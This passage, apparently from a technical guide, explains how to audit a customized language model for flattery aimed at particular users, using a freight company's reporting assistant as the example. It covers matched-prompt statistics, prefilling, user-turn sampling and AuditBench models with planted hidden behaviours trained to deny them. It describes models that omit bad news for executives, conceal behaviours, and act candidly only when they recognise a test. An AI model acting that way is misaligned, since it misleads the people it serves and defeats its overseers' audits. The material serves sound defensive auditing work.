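The first two rows are the closest to a matched-prompt test, since they keep the question fixed and swap one person's profile for another's. They differ by 6.6 points, but identity alone doesn't explain the difference, because the probe was tailored only to the first person. The chief executive's question about the acquisition likewise fits the chief executive's profile better than the analyst's, so an ordinary model might produce a gap of about six or seven points between the two users.

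Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect these figures to overstate the effect in natural use, because synthetic people express their preferences more clearly and uniformly than real ones. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to an assistant that reasons at length before answering. The yes-or-no measure, however, can miss smaller changes. Several models that almost never agreed inappropriately still moved toward agreement on the seven-step scale, for example from a soft challenge to a neutral reply.

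The evidence on rank and expertise is less consistent. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* attached the same wrong hint to medical exam questions and credited it to people of four ranks. When the hint was credited to a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to 15 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 29 percent for Qwen3-8B and 34 percent for Gemma-2-9B. Crediting it to a first-year medical student hardly changed accuracy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, however, the user's claimed expertise made almost no difference.

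Two differences in design may account for this. The medical experiment credits the answer to a third party and places the hint after the question. *When Truth Is Overridden* instead varies the user's expertise and places the opinion before the question. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* points to the order as a key difference, and the 9.9-point effect of moving a claim makes that explanation plausible, although nobody seems to have tested it directly.

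Other work mostly supports an effect of third-party authority on models' answers. Guo and colleagues found that models were generally more likely to switch answers when an expert backed the new one, but the pattern varied by model. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that the label for who holds a belief (human experts, friends or other language models) can influence a model more than the information in the belief. None of these experiments tested whether a model gives less bad news to the person who runs the company, so the auditor has to measure the normal gap rather than look it up.

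A gap can also be justified. *BASIL* (2025) points out that changing a prompt to test for sycophancy may introduce valid evidence, in which case a different answer is a rational update. The chief executive signs the accounts, so a model might reasonably treat the loss as already known to that reader. The auditor can rule out this explanation by adding a line to both versions saying that the reader has not yet seen the figures. But the added line might itself prompt the model to be thorough and so suppress the flattery, so the auditor also has to test the question without it.

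### Subtracting the base model's gap

The remedy is to run the same items on the base model and subtract its gap. The earlier definition gave the base model a single sycophancy rate, S₀. Since ordinary models respond to identity, that rate now has to depend on who asks. For one topic, let S(p) and S(a) be the customized model's omission rates when the principal and the analyst ask, and let S₀(p) and S₀(a) be the base model's rates on the same items. The corrected measure is a difference of differences:

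D = [S(p) − S(a)] − [S₀(p) − S₀(a)]

To see what the subtraction removes, suppose four things determine the rates. The base model omits the loss from the analyst's answers at rate b. Ordinary deference adds r when the chief executive asks. Customization adds g for everyone, perhaps because the company wanted shorter answers, and x for the chief executive alone. Then:

- S₀(a) = b and S₀(p) = b + r, so the base model's gap is r.
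- S(a) = b + g and S(p) = b + g + r + x, so the customized model's gap is r + x.

Subtracting one gap from the other leaves D = x, the flattery that customization reserved for the chief executive.

Here are three possible results for the freight company. In each, the base model omits the loss from 12 percent of its answers to the chief executive and 5 percent of its answers to the analyst, a gap of 7 percentage points.

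| What customization did | Customized model: chief executive / analyst | Raw gap | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught flattery toward the chief executive | 70% / 5% | 65 | 58 |
| Changed almost nothing | 13% / 5% | 8 | 1 |
| Made the model softer with everyone | 37% / 30% | 7 | 0 |

In the second case, an auditor who looked only at the raw gap might blame the company for behaviour that came with the base model. The third case is a real fault, since the analyst now misses the loss six times as often. But it is not conditional sycophancy, and an ordinary test would find it.

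The auditor should calculate D for each item before averaging, so that one odd question can't produce the whole result unnoticed. The auditor should also calculate D separately for each outcome. If the base model scores the second proposal 4.5 for the chief executive and 4.0 for the analyst, and the customized model scores it 7.7 and 4.2, then D is 3.5 − 0.5, or 3 points out of 10.

D measures only what customization changed. If the base model already hid the loss from chief executives half the time, D could be zero even though chief executives still received bad answers, so the raw gap belongs in the results too.

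The derivation also assumes that the effects add up in percentage points, which can fail when the rates change a lot. Suppose customization raises the omission rate to 30 percent for the analyst and 53 percent for the chief executive. D is then 23 − 7, or 16 percentage points, which looks like special treatment. But the chief executive's odds of omission (the chance of omission divided by the chance of disclosure) are about 2.6 times the analyst's in both models, so the relative disadvantage hasn't changed. Both scales are valid, but a finding that appears on both is much safer than one that appears on only one. The difference between 70 and 5 percent appears clearly on both.

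SycoDrift is a real example of the same difficulty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a difference of differences to compare the effect of a matched profile with and without the long maths and science conversation. Measured in percentage points, the effect was clearly smaller with the conversation, by 3.1 points. Their model of the odds also estimated a smaller effect, but its margin of error included no change. The two analyses differed in other ways too, so the choice of scale may not fully explain the different results.

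### When there is no base model

A company that rents a model may find that the provider has withdrawn the version the company customized. Another general model is a poor substitute because the matched profile in SycoDrift moved some models over 20 points more than others, so a badly chosen substitute could distort D by that much. An earlier release from the same family is probably better, but that is also a guess.

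The auditor can instead use the customized model as its own control by subtracting the gap on a topic where the principal has no stake. If the gap is 65 points on the acquisition and 7 on late deliveries, the difference is 58. This works only when the person and the topic together trigger the flattery. If the model flatters the chief executive about everything, the gap might be 65 points on both topics, and the difference would be zero. Comparing the chief executive with several other senior staff partly makes up for this limitation, as long as the model doesn't flatter them all.

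### When the customization is in the system prompt

If the company changed only the instructions and memory, removing them is an easy way to get the base model. But the system prompt should keep the line that names the user. Without that line, the base model couldn't tell the two users apart, so its gap would be near zero even if it normally treats them differently, and D would roughly equal the raw gap.

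The auditor should replace only the company's instructions and notes with neutral text of the same length, and keep the identity line and the access to the ledgers. The filler matters because a cue can weaken when more text separates it from the question. In SycoDrift, the matched profile added only 3.87 points when the long maths and science conversation came between it and the probe.

A company that both fine-tuned the model and wrote instructions for it has four versions to test. The gaps might look like this:

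| Weights | Instructions and memory | Gap between chief executive and analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Neutral | 7 points |
| Base | Company's | 9 points |
| Fine-tuned | Neutral | 8 points |
| Fine-tuned | Company's | 65 points |

In this example, neither change has much effect alone. An auditor who tested the fine-tuned weights with neutral instructions would get a D of 1 point and miss the problem. If D in the second row were 65 points, the instructions or the memory would be enough to explain the flattery, and the company could probably fix it by editing that text.

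### When the model recognizes a test

Two hundred nearly identical questions about one acquisition, each with a tidy ledger extract attached, look artificial and unlike ordinary work. A model that treats them as a test may be candid with everyone. All four rates would then be low and D would be close to zero, as with an honest model. Lamerton and Roger's planted loyalty, which required a realistic scenario, shows that this risk is real.

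Besides replaying real questions, the auditor can use full ledgers and the live interface, mix the test questions with routine requests, and vary the wording between pairs but keep it identical within each pair. If the auditor may see the chief executive's past conversations, they can compare them with the test answers to check whether these steps worked. If the assistant left out the loss in 8 of 12 real answers but in only 1 of 20 test answers under the same identity, the test is missing something present in the live system, and the low test rate is no reason to clear the model.

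## How many tests are needed and what a clean result shows

The number of answers an auditor has to collect depends on how often the prompts contain the trigger and how much more often the model omits bad news when the trigger is present. For both reasons, an auditor who works from a list of suspected triggers needs fewer answers than one who asks questions at random.

### Asking questions at random

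Suppose the freight company's auditor ignores the list and draws prompts from everything the staff type. The trigger appears in 1 prompt in 10,000, and the model omits the loss 70 percent of the time when it does. Each random prompt then has a probability r = 0.0001 × 0.7 = 0.00007 of producing the flattery. The chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). For a 95 percent chance of at least one activation, that has to fall to 0.05, which gives

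n = ln(1/0.05) / r ≈ 3 / 0.00007 ≈ 43,000.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same formula and applies it to a milder case. If a trigger is present in 1 query in 1,000, it takes 2,996 queries to hit it with the same confidence.

An auditor can trigger the flattery without noticing it, because a single answer that leaves out a loss looks like any other incomplete answer. The 43,000 prompts would trigger the flattery about three times on average. If the model also omits a required fact from 5 percent of its ordinary answers, the auditor will have about 2,150 ordinary omissions as well, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 45. The auditor would need about 88 million prompts to detect the flattery as a shift in the overall omission rate, even if they knew the normal rate exactly.

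The formula also works in reverse. If a behaviour never appears in n trials, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is the r that solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n. Zero events in 300 trials therefore puts the rate below about 1 percent. This "rule of three" only suits outcomes that ordinary answers never produce, such as a claim that the acquisition made a profit. It also bounds the rate only for the mix of prompts the auditor drew, so zero events in 43,000 random prompts is compatible with a 70 percent rate for the chief executive.

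Auditors should not replace the rule with the standard interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval shrinks to zero width when no events occur, which wrongly suggests that the rate is known to be zero. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, either of which takes a few lines of code.

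Some methods are designed to get more information from a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest values to forecast behaviour at the scale of deployment. This works only if some queries in the sample come close to producing the behaviour. If only the chief executive's profile sets off the flattery, the analysts' questions may give nothing to extrapolate from.

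Srivastava also proves that choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case, where the trigger could be anything and every query has the same small chance of hitting it. The freight company doesn't face this worst case, because its 1,000 cells of identities and topics are far more likely to contain the trigger than 1,000 random prompts.

### Sample sizes for one cell and for a thousand

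To test a cell, the auditor collects n answers under the suspect identity and n under the analyst's. Each set is an arm of the test. Let p₁ be the analyst's true omission rate and p₂ the suspect's. The observed gap between them then has a standard error of

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

An auditor who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm flags any gap larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, the observed gap would fall short of it half the time and the test would miss half of the real cases. To catch 80 percent of them, which statisticians call 80 percent power, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

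n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the general version of this formula. Assuming a normal omission rate of 10 percent instead of the 5 percent used so far is prudent for planning, because a higher normal rate makes a given gap harder to detect. For a rise from 10 to 60 percent, n is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.24) / 0.25, or about 11 answers per arm.

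That is enough for one test, but across 1,000 cells, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each would produce about 50 false alarms in a perfectly candid model. The Bonferroni correction divides the risk by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 for each cell. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent. The 1.96 in the formula becomes 4.06, and the sample sizes roughly triple.

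| Omission rate, analyst → suspect | Answers per arm, one test | Answers per arm, 1,000 tests | Total for 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 60% | 11 | 32 | 64,000 |
| 10% → 30% | 59 | 180 | 360,000 |
| 10% → 20% | 197 | 600 | 1.2 million |

All 40 comparisons on a topic can use the same analyst answers, which cuts these totals nearly in half. An unlucky set of analyst answers would then distort all 40, so it makes sense to use some of the saving to collect more analyst answers.

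The required sample size depends much more on the size of the gap than on the number of tests. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) note in *Statistical primer* that halving the effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it, and that subject experts, not the statistician, should choose the smallest effect worth finding. For the freight company, searching for gaps as small as the base model's own 7 points makes sense only with the corrected measure D, which needs four arms instead of two. If the base model treats both users alike, detecting the rise from 10 to 60 percent with D takes about 16 answers per arm for a single test, or roughly three times as many answers in total as with the raw gap. The auditor can save money by screening on the raw gap and computing D only for the cells that stand out.

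*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language model evaluations, offers two corrections that are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but is slightly more lenient after the first finding. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells. If 20 cells are affected, Benjamini-Hochberg reduces the number of answers needed per arm from 32 to the low twenties. If the only affected cell is the one for the chief executive and the acquisition, the number stays at 32, because a lone finding still has to pass at 0.00005.

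Economists face the same problem when they test employers by sending matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, estimated that 17 percent of employers discriminate. Sending 10 applications to each job would detect only 7 to 10 percent of the discriminatory jobs, at false alarm rates below 0.2 percent. An employer would notice hundreds of applications for one vacancy, but an auditor can ask a model with its memory switched off the same question hundreds of times, limited mainly by cost.

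### Small samples and repeated questions

The 11 in the table is too low. The formula assumes that the observed gap follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when only one omission is expected in the analyst's arm. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't make that assumption, would detect a rise from 10 to 60 percent only 56 percent of the time with 11 answers per arm. Hickey and colleagues' version of the formula, which uses the average of the two rates, raises the 11 to 14 and the 32 to 42. Adding the continuity correction described in *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design* brings them to about 17 and 46. The larger sample sizes in the table hardly change. With fewer than nine answers per arm, Fisher's test can't pass the Bonferroni threshold even if the model omits the loss every time for one user and never for the other.

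All of these figures assume independent answers. 46 answers to one question are not independent evidence about a topic, because they share the question's wording and anything in it that invites a soft reply. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates that treating every generated answer as independent would have inflated the effective sample size of one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

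The standard adjustment divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.3, then 46 answers from two questions (23 each) count as about six independent answers, while 46 answers from 23 questions (two each) count as about 35.

Qiu (2026) tested this adjustment on real evaluation results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. A score based on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. In the second case, 95 percent confidence intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only about half the time. ρ was about 0.74 for variants of one maths template and 0.03 for programming tasks from one code repository,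 so the auditor can't reuse a value from elsewhere. A pilot on a few cells should give a usable estimate. On the programming benchmark, the results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new one to within 3 percent, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

The matched-prompt design reduces this problem because both users get the same questions, so any difficulty common to both arms cancels out of the gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference question by question for this reason. The gap itself still varies from one question to the next. Repeating each question also helps, up to a point. In Miller's worked example, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, six answers cut it by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. If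 the chief executive has asked only a dozen real questions about the acquisition, collecting six answers to each is reasonable, but sixty would add little.

A larger audit can handle all of this in one statistical model, with separate terms for the identity, the topic and the individual question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, argues for explicit models of this kind in AI benchmarking generally. But no statistical model can make up for testing a cell with a single question, because that cell has no data on how other questions would have turned out.

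### Pooling the topics

Testing each person's average over a mixture of questions reduces the number of tests from 1,000 to 40. A few thousand answers are then enough to detect flattery that depends only on the person.

When flattery is confined to one topic in 25, averaging across the topics shrinks a 50-point gap to 2 points. Detecting a gap that small, such as a rise from 10 to 12 percent, takes about 3,840 answers per arm for a single test and about 8,100 after correction for 40 tests. The 40 tests together then need roughly 650,000 answers, around ten times as many as testing the 1,000 cells one by one. Pooled tests are worth running first because they need few answers to catch broad flattery, but a clean pooled result is no evidence against the narrow kind.

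A group test doesn't have to use the average. *stageR*, a method from genetics, first tests whether anything within a group differs and only then tests the individual members. Here, the auditor would first test whether the chief executive's answers differ from the analyst's on any of the 25 topics. A large gap on one topic then can't be averaged away, but the 24 unaffected topics still add noise, so the method is better suited to flattery that covers several topics than to flattery that covers one.

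### Screening in two stages

A more efficient approach is to test every cell briefly, then use the remaining tests on the suspicious ones. Suppose the auditor collects ten answers per cell, each to a different question, with no analyst arm, and flags a cell if at least four answers omit the required fact. If answers in normal cells omit the fact 10 percent of the time, each normal cell has a 1.3 percent chance of being flagged, so about 13 of the 999 normal cells would be flagged. A cell with a 60 percent omission rate would be flagged 94.5 percent of the time.

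The second stage adds the analyst for comparison, collects 40 fresh answers per arm for each of the 14 or so flagged cells, and corrects for 14 tests instead of 1,000. A real gap of 50 points will almost certainly pass this stage. The whole procedure takes about 11,000 answers and finds the affected cell about 94 percent of the time. A single-stage test would need some 86,000 answers to find it as often, although part of the reduction comes from leaving out the analyst in the first stage.

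The screen is much worse at finding mild flattery. It would flag a cell with a 20 percent omission rate only 12 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to two omissions would catch 62 percent of such cells, but it would also flag about 260 cells without flattery.

The second stage should use new answers. A cell gets flagged partly by chance, so its first ten answers overstate its true rate. Zehetmayer and Posch (2012), in *False discovery rate control in two-stage designs*, developed procedures that pool the data from both stages while still controlling false alarms. With only ten first-stage answers per cell, pooling probably adds too little to justify the complexity.

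The job-application studies show how unreliable a first list can be. In an experiment that sent up to 1,000 applications to each of 108 firms, applications with distinctively Black names drew 7 percent fewer employer contacts, but *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) reports significant uncertainty in the estimate for any single firm. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (2026) applied a rule for choosing which of the firms a regulator should investigate. The rule picked 35, but only 17 of them could be said with statistical confidence to belong on the list.

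The auditor can also use more than two stages. *Distilled Sensing* (2010) analyses a procedure that repeatedly takes rough measurements of the remaining candidates and drops the least promising. It proves that this procedure can find far weaker signals than a single round with the same total effort. For the freight company, a third round would mainly help detect gaps of 10 or 20 points, provided the early rounds drop only the cells that clearly seem free of flattery.

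### Several identities in one prompt

Laboratories sometimes save tests by mixing blood samples and testing the mixture. An auditor could similarly mention ten people in a single message, for example an email thread with ten signatures. If the answer omits the loss, the auditor splits the group and tries again. In the ideal case, 40 identities would need only four prompts per topic.

Naming several people in one prompt can't reveal the flattery if it appears only when the model sees one clear identity. A model that learned to flatter from briefings addressed to the chief executive alone may treat a ten-person thread as a group message and answer it candidly. A profile field holds only one user, so it can't be tested this way at all. A positive result from a mixed prompt is a useful lead, but a negative result doesn't rule out flattery reserved for someone in the group.

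### What a clean result supports

If the auditor tests all 1,000 cells with 46 answers per arm, each to a different question, and no cell passes the corrected threshold, some cells may still differ between arms. The auditor should therefore report how large a difference the tests could have missed.

In a typical cell, 5 of the 46 answers omit the required fact under each identity. Considered alone, that result is compatible at 95 percent confidence with a true gap of up to about 14 percentage points. If the auditor wants 95 percent confidence in all 1,000 statements at once, the limit rises to about 31 points. Among 1,000 cells with no true gap, the largest difference arising by chance will probably be about nine omissions, such as 11 against 2. A cell with that difference wouldn't reach the threshold, but its limit is about 50 points. The audit as a whole therefore rules out gaps above about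 50 points in the cells it tested, which excludes the reporting assistant's 65-point gap but not a gap of 30 points.

Collecting more answers in the worst-looking cells will tighten the limit. For a single cell, with 300 fresh answers per arm and omission rates of 10 percent in both arms, the limit would fall to about 5 percentage points.

An auditor can check the whole procedure by planting a fault in a copy of the system, such as an instruction to leave out one fictional manager's losses. If the tests miss the fault, a clean result on the real system is worth very little. Finding it makes a clean result more credible, although flattery that a model picked up in training may be subtler than an explicit instruction.

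No sample size extends the result to a cue the auditor never tried. Srivastava's proof rests on a simple observation: if two models behave identically except when the trigger is present, and no test contains the trigger, then the two sets of answers have the same distribution and no analysis can tell them apart. (Stronger theorems, about backdoors that nobody can feasibly find, belong with the methods for recovering triggers.)

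Random sampling helps only a little with the part of the list the auditor doesn't test in full. Suppose the auditor tests the 100 most suspicious cells, then draws 100 at random from the other 900 and finds nothing. Even if the test never misses an affected cell, up to 25 of those 900 could still be affected at 95 percent confidence. If exactly one is affected, the random sample had an 89 percent chance of leaving it out. The bound doesn't cover cells that were never on the list.

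A statement of the result could read:

> From 3 to 14 March we tested the live reporting assistant with 40 identities and 25 topics, supplying each identity through the user profile. For each of the 1,000 combinations, we compared 46 answers with 46 answers given to an analyst. After correction for 1,000 comparisons, no combination showed a significantly higher rate of omitted bad news. In any one combination, the test had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 10 to 60 percent, but less than a 10 percent chance for a rise from 10 to 30 percent. With 95 percent confidence for all combinations together, no combination had an increase of more than 50 percentage points. We did not test other identities, topics, channels or added conditions, and we draw no conclusion about them. The result applies to the model, instructions and memory files in use on those dates.

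## Red-teaming through conversation

Matched prompts can only test the identities, topics and cues that the auditor thought to list. Red-teaming can find triggers that aren't on the list. A person or another language model talks to the customized model and tries to provoke the hidden behaviour or get the model to describe it. This search is less systematic than testing with matched prompts, and its success depends heavily on how the model acquired the behaviour.

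### Test models with a known behaviour

Nobody knows which companies' models flatter their executives, so researchers score red-teaming methods on test models with planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*, covering 14 behaviours. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers implanted each behaviour in four models, using either chat transcripts in which the assistant shows the behaviour or documents that describe it, and then gave each model either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

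Two of the 14 behaviours are forms of flattery. The "Flattery" models flatter every user, while the "Contextual Optimism" models give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behave normally with everyone else. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reprints the instruction for the second behaviour, which applies when the user claims to do AI safety research at Anthropic and also tells the model to sound optimistic about the future of AI. This is very close to the freight company's suspected problem, because an identity cue in the user's message triggers undeserved praise.

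To compare methods, Sheshadri and colleagues had an auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate every model. The default agent could set system prompts, send messages and continue conversations. In 12 other configurations, it had one extra tool. The agent ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. Each configuration had 16 runs per model, so its overall score is based on 896 runs.

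### Asking the model directly

The simplest approach is to ask the model whether it treats some users differently. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, before any training against confession, the document-trained models in AuditBench admitted their behaviour on about 51 percent of the test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9 percent. After the stronger version of that training, both rates were about 2 percent or lower.

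A company that accidentally teaches its model to flatter executives has no reason to train it to deny the flattery, so the rates from before the denial training are more relevant. But an archive of executive briefings gives the model examples of softened reports without describing them as softened. The archive is therefore more like the transcripts than the documents, so 9 percent is probably a better guide than 51 percent.

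A denial is also weak evidence that a model lacks the behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) considers two reasons why the AuditBench models with the stronger training rarely confess. They may be hiding the behaviour, or they may have little insight into it. The paper favours lack of insight but acknowledges that the two are hard to separate, because both predict fewer confessions. The reporting assistant could therefore sincerely claim to treat everyone alike and be wrong.

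Researchers can train models to report their own behaviours more accurately. On AuditBench models trained on transcripts, a method called *WaXup* (2026) raised the rate of accurate reports above a baseline by 5.1 percentage points for models with weaker training against confessing and 7.3 points for those with stronger training. These were relative gains of 28 and 44 percent, which implies that the final rates were still only about 23 or 24 percent.

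Confessions can also be false. Lamerton and Roger warned their grading model that language models often invent hidden objectives under this kind of questioning. Even so, when the researchers reviewed the answers it flagged by hand, they confirmed only 67 percent of them. If the reporting assistant admits to favouring the chief executive, the auditor should ask it the same leading question about a depot manager and see whether it also admits to favouring the manager.

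Asking the model about a particular answer is probably more useful than asking about its character, because it can respond without any insight into its own habits. After the assistant gives the chief executive its cheerful summary, the auditor can ask in the same conversation, "What did you leave out that the board would want to know?" If the assistant then mentions the $40 million loss, it had the fact available and omitted it. The auditor still needs to compare the summary with the answer it gave the analyst.

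### Starting the answer for the model

Some interfaces let the auditor write the first words of the model's answer and have the model continue it. This technique, called prefilling, can get past a refusal or a standard denial. For the reporting assistant, the auditor might begin the answer with "When the chief executive asks about the acquisition, I leave out".

The model will probably finish this sentence with something plausible whether or not it is true, so the auditor should try the same opening with other job titles and on the base model. Suppose the customized model writes "the losses" in 30 of 50 continuations about the chief executive but only 4 of 50 about the analyst, while the base model does so in about 5 of 50 for both. That would be a good reason to test the pair properly, but 30 of 50 without any comparison would mean very little.

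Prefilling alone did not help the AuditBench agent. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that the agent often supplied words the model would likely have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

### Making the model write the user's message

A chat model processes a conversation as one continuous text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Normally the software adds the marker for the assistant's turn and the model writes an answer. In user-turn sampling, the auditor adds the marker for the user's turn instead, so the model writes a likely user message. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) introduced the technique. If a model was fine-tuned on conversations with a particular kind of user, the messages it writes may reveal what kind of user that was.

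The AuditBench agent caught Contextual Optimism this way. Sheshadri and colleagues describe how the models generated user messages such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety", which gave the agent the idea of claiming to work at different AI companies and comparing the replies. The comparison, in effect a rough matched-prompt test, exposed the favouritism.

The technique worked even on a model that had not been directly trained to imitate those users. When Sheshadri and colleagues used transcripts to implant behaviours, they trained the model only on the assistant's messages. The model still learned something about the users, presumably because the assistant's replies reflected who was asking.

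The number of samples matters a lot, but agents often tried a tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. If 2 percent of the generated user messages mention the trigger, five samples have a 10 percent chance of including at least one such message, ten have an 18 percent chance, and 100 have an 87 percent chance. In the scaffolded version of the tool, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied openings, the target adds a user message to each, and the agent receives the whole batch.

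The default agent rarely identified Contextual Optimism, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user-turn sampling, the agent identified it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model (95 percent interval about 72 to 99 percent) and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one (about 64 to 97 percent). Both models had the weaker training against confession. The intervals describe repeated audits of these two models, so they don't show how well the tool would work on other models.

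Sheshadri and colleagues do not discuss any such success on the versions with the stronger training. For the transcript-trained version, the averages over all 14 behaviours are discouraging. The tools succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on average, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than the default agent, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Going from zero to 14 successes in 16 on Contextual Optimism alone would raise a tool's average by 6.25 points, so a tool could have improved that much there only if it did worse on other behaviours. The document-trained version may be easier to catch. A related tool, which has the target continue raw text with no chat format, averaged 82.6 percent on those models even after the stronger training.

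### Sampling users at the freight company

The freight company's auditor could have the customized model and its base model each generate 1,000 user messages under the same system prompt. If 30 of the customized model's messages mention the board or the leadership team and only two of the base model's do, the fine-tuning data probably contained conversations with senior readers. The auditor should then add any unfamiliar names or phrases from those messages to the list of identity cues.

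These counts would not show that the model flatters anyone, because a company that fine-tuned its model on candid briefings to executives would see the same increase. User-turn sampling identifies the audience in the model's training data, but testing whether the model treats that audience differently requires comparing its answers to them with its answers to other people.

It can also fail to reveal whom the model flatters. If the training examples identified the chief executive in a profile field, the users' messages may never have mentioned a title, so the model would be unlikely to write one. Having the model continue raw text may work better in that case. If the company's briefings begin with "To:", the auditor could give the model that heading alone and count the names it fills in. No published test has tried either method on a model that learned to flatter from ordinary business documents.

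Access is another obstacle. Sheshadri and colleagues say their default agent's access is similar to what most commercial APIs offer, and user-turn sampling requires more control over the prompt's format than that. An auditor whose company rents its model may have to ask the provider to run the samples.

### Playing out scenarios with Petri

Petri is an open-source auditing agent that tests a model in longer conversations. The auditor supplies short descriptions of situations, called seeds. For each seed, one language model plays out the situation with the target over several turns, and another scores the transcript for various kinds of bad behaviour. This can reveal behaviour that takes time to appear, such as giving way after the user insists.

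Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 default seeds three times on each AuditBench model, with up to 15 turns per conversation. They kept the 50 transcripts per model that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour and let the investigator agent read them. The agent succeeded in 30.9 percent of runs with these transcripts, compared with 35.5 percent for the default agent.

The average combines very different results for different behaviours. The "Defer-To-Users" models agree with users who are wrong, and this often takes more than one exchange to become apparent. The agent identified this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts and in 17 of 64 without them. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it identified the behaviour in 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts and in 60 of 64 without them.

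The default seeds are poorly suited to finding conditional flattery. Most of them give the model an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, and none would mention the freight company's acquisition. The selection rule is also a problem, because a polite summary that leaves out a loss is neither bizarre nor obviously concerning. The auditor would have to write new seeds and add the required facts to the scoring instructions. In one such seed, the chief executive could prepare for a board meeting, ask about the acquisition and then share the proposal to buy a second rival.

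Running the same seed with an analyst as the user does not produce matched prompts, because the model playing the user adapts to each reply. The two conversations soon diverge, so a difference in the answers may come from a difference in the questions. The judge also reads the whole conversation, which shows who is asking. If a scenario produces a suspicious answer, the auditor should replay the user's messages word for word under each identity and use a grader that can't see the identities.

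The auditor should also check whether the model treats the scenario as a test. Petri's judges can score a conversation for realism and for signs that the target recognizes an evaluation. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) argues that the context an automated auditor receives can affect what it elicits. In one of the paper's comparisons, with 20 conversations per condition, Grok tested a DeepSeek model for compliance with harmful requests. The average realism score was 7.82 when Grok had no extra material and 7.40 when it had a real codebase. Adding authentic material, such as real ledgers, may therefore not be enough to make a scenario convincing.

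### How often the AuditBench agents succeeded

The following rates cover all 56 models. "By hand" means the agent wrote each input itself, and "in batches" means a helper model generated many inputs at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (default agent) | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or raw text, by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
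| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| User-turn sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Raw text, in batches | 58.0% |

The last three rows use the same techniques as the row above them, so all of their extra success comes from the number and variety of inputs the agent saw. Most of the improvement was on document-trained models. On transcript-trained models, the improvement was modest with the weaker training against confession and largely disappeared with the stronger training.

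The rates are for corrected models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in the data had taught many of the models with the stronger training to write users' replies into their own answers, so they retrained those models and repeated the experiments. The correction mattered for user-turn sampling in particular, because a model that writes users' messages by mistake could make the technique look better or worse than it is.

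Unconditional flattery was easier to find. A model that flatters everyone does so in ordinary replies, and the default agent reliably identified it without any special tool. Contextual Optimism also produces effusive praise, but the default agent would have had to think of claiming to work at Anthropic to see any. Defer-To-Users is between the two in difficulty, because the agent only has to make a mistake and stick to it. The difficulty seems to depend mainly on how specific the trigger is, so a good score on flattery in general is weak evidence about flattery reserved for a few people.

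### Why agents waste good evidence

A tool can produce the right clue without improving the agent's guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to several of the agent's habits.

Agents underuse tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. The agent with the manual version succeeded only about 15 percent of the time on behaviours trained in through documents, which the batch version reliably exposed.

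Tools can also distract the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent. In half of those runs, they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which the default agent almost never considered. Another tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the change led models to admit faults they did not have. With that tool, the success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

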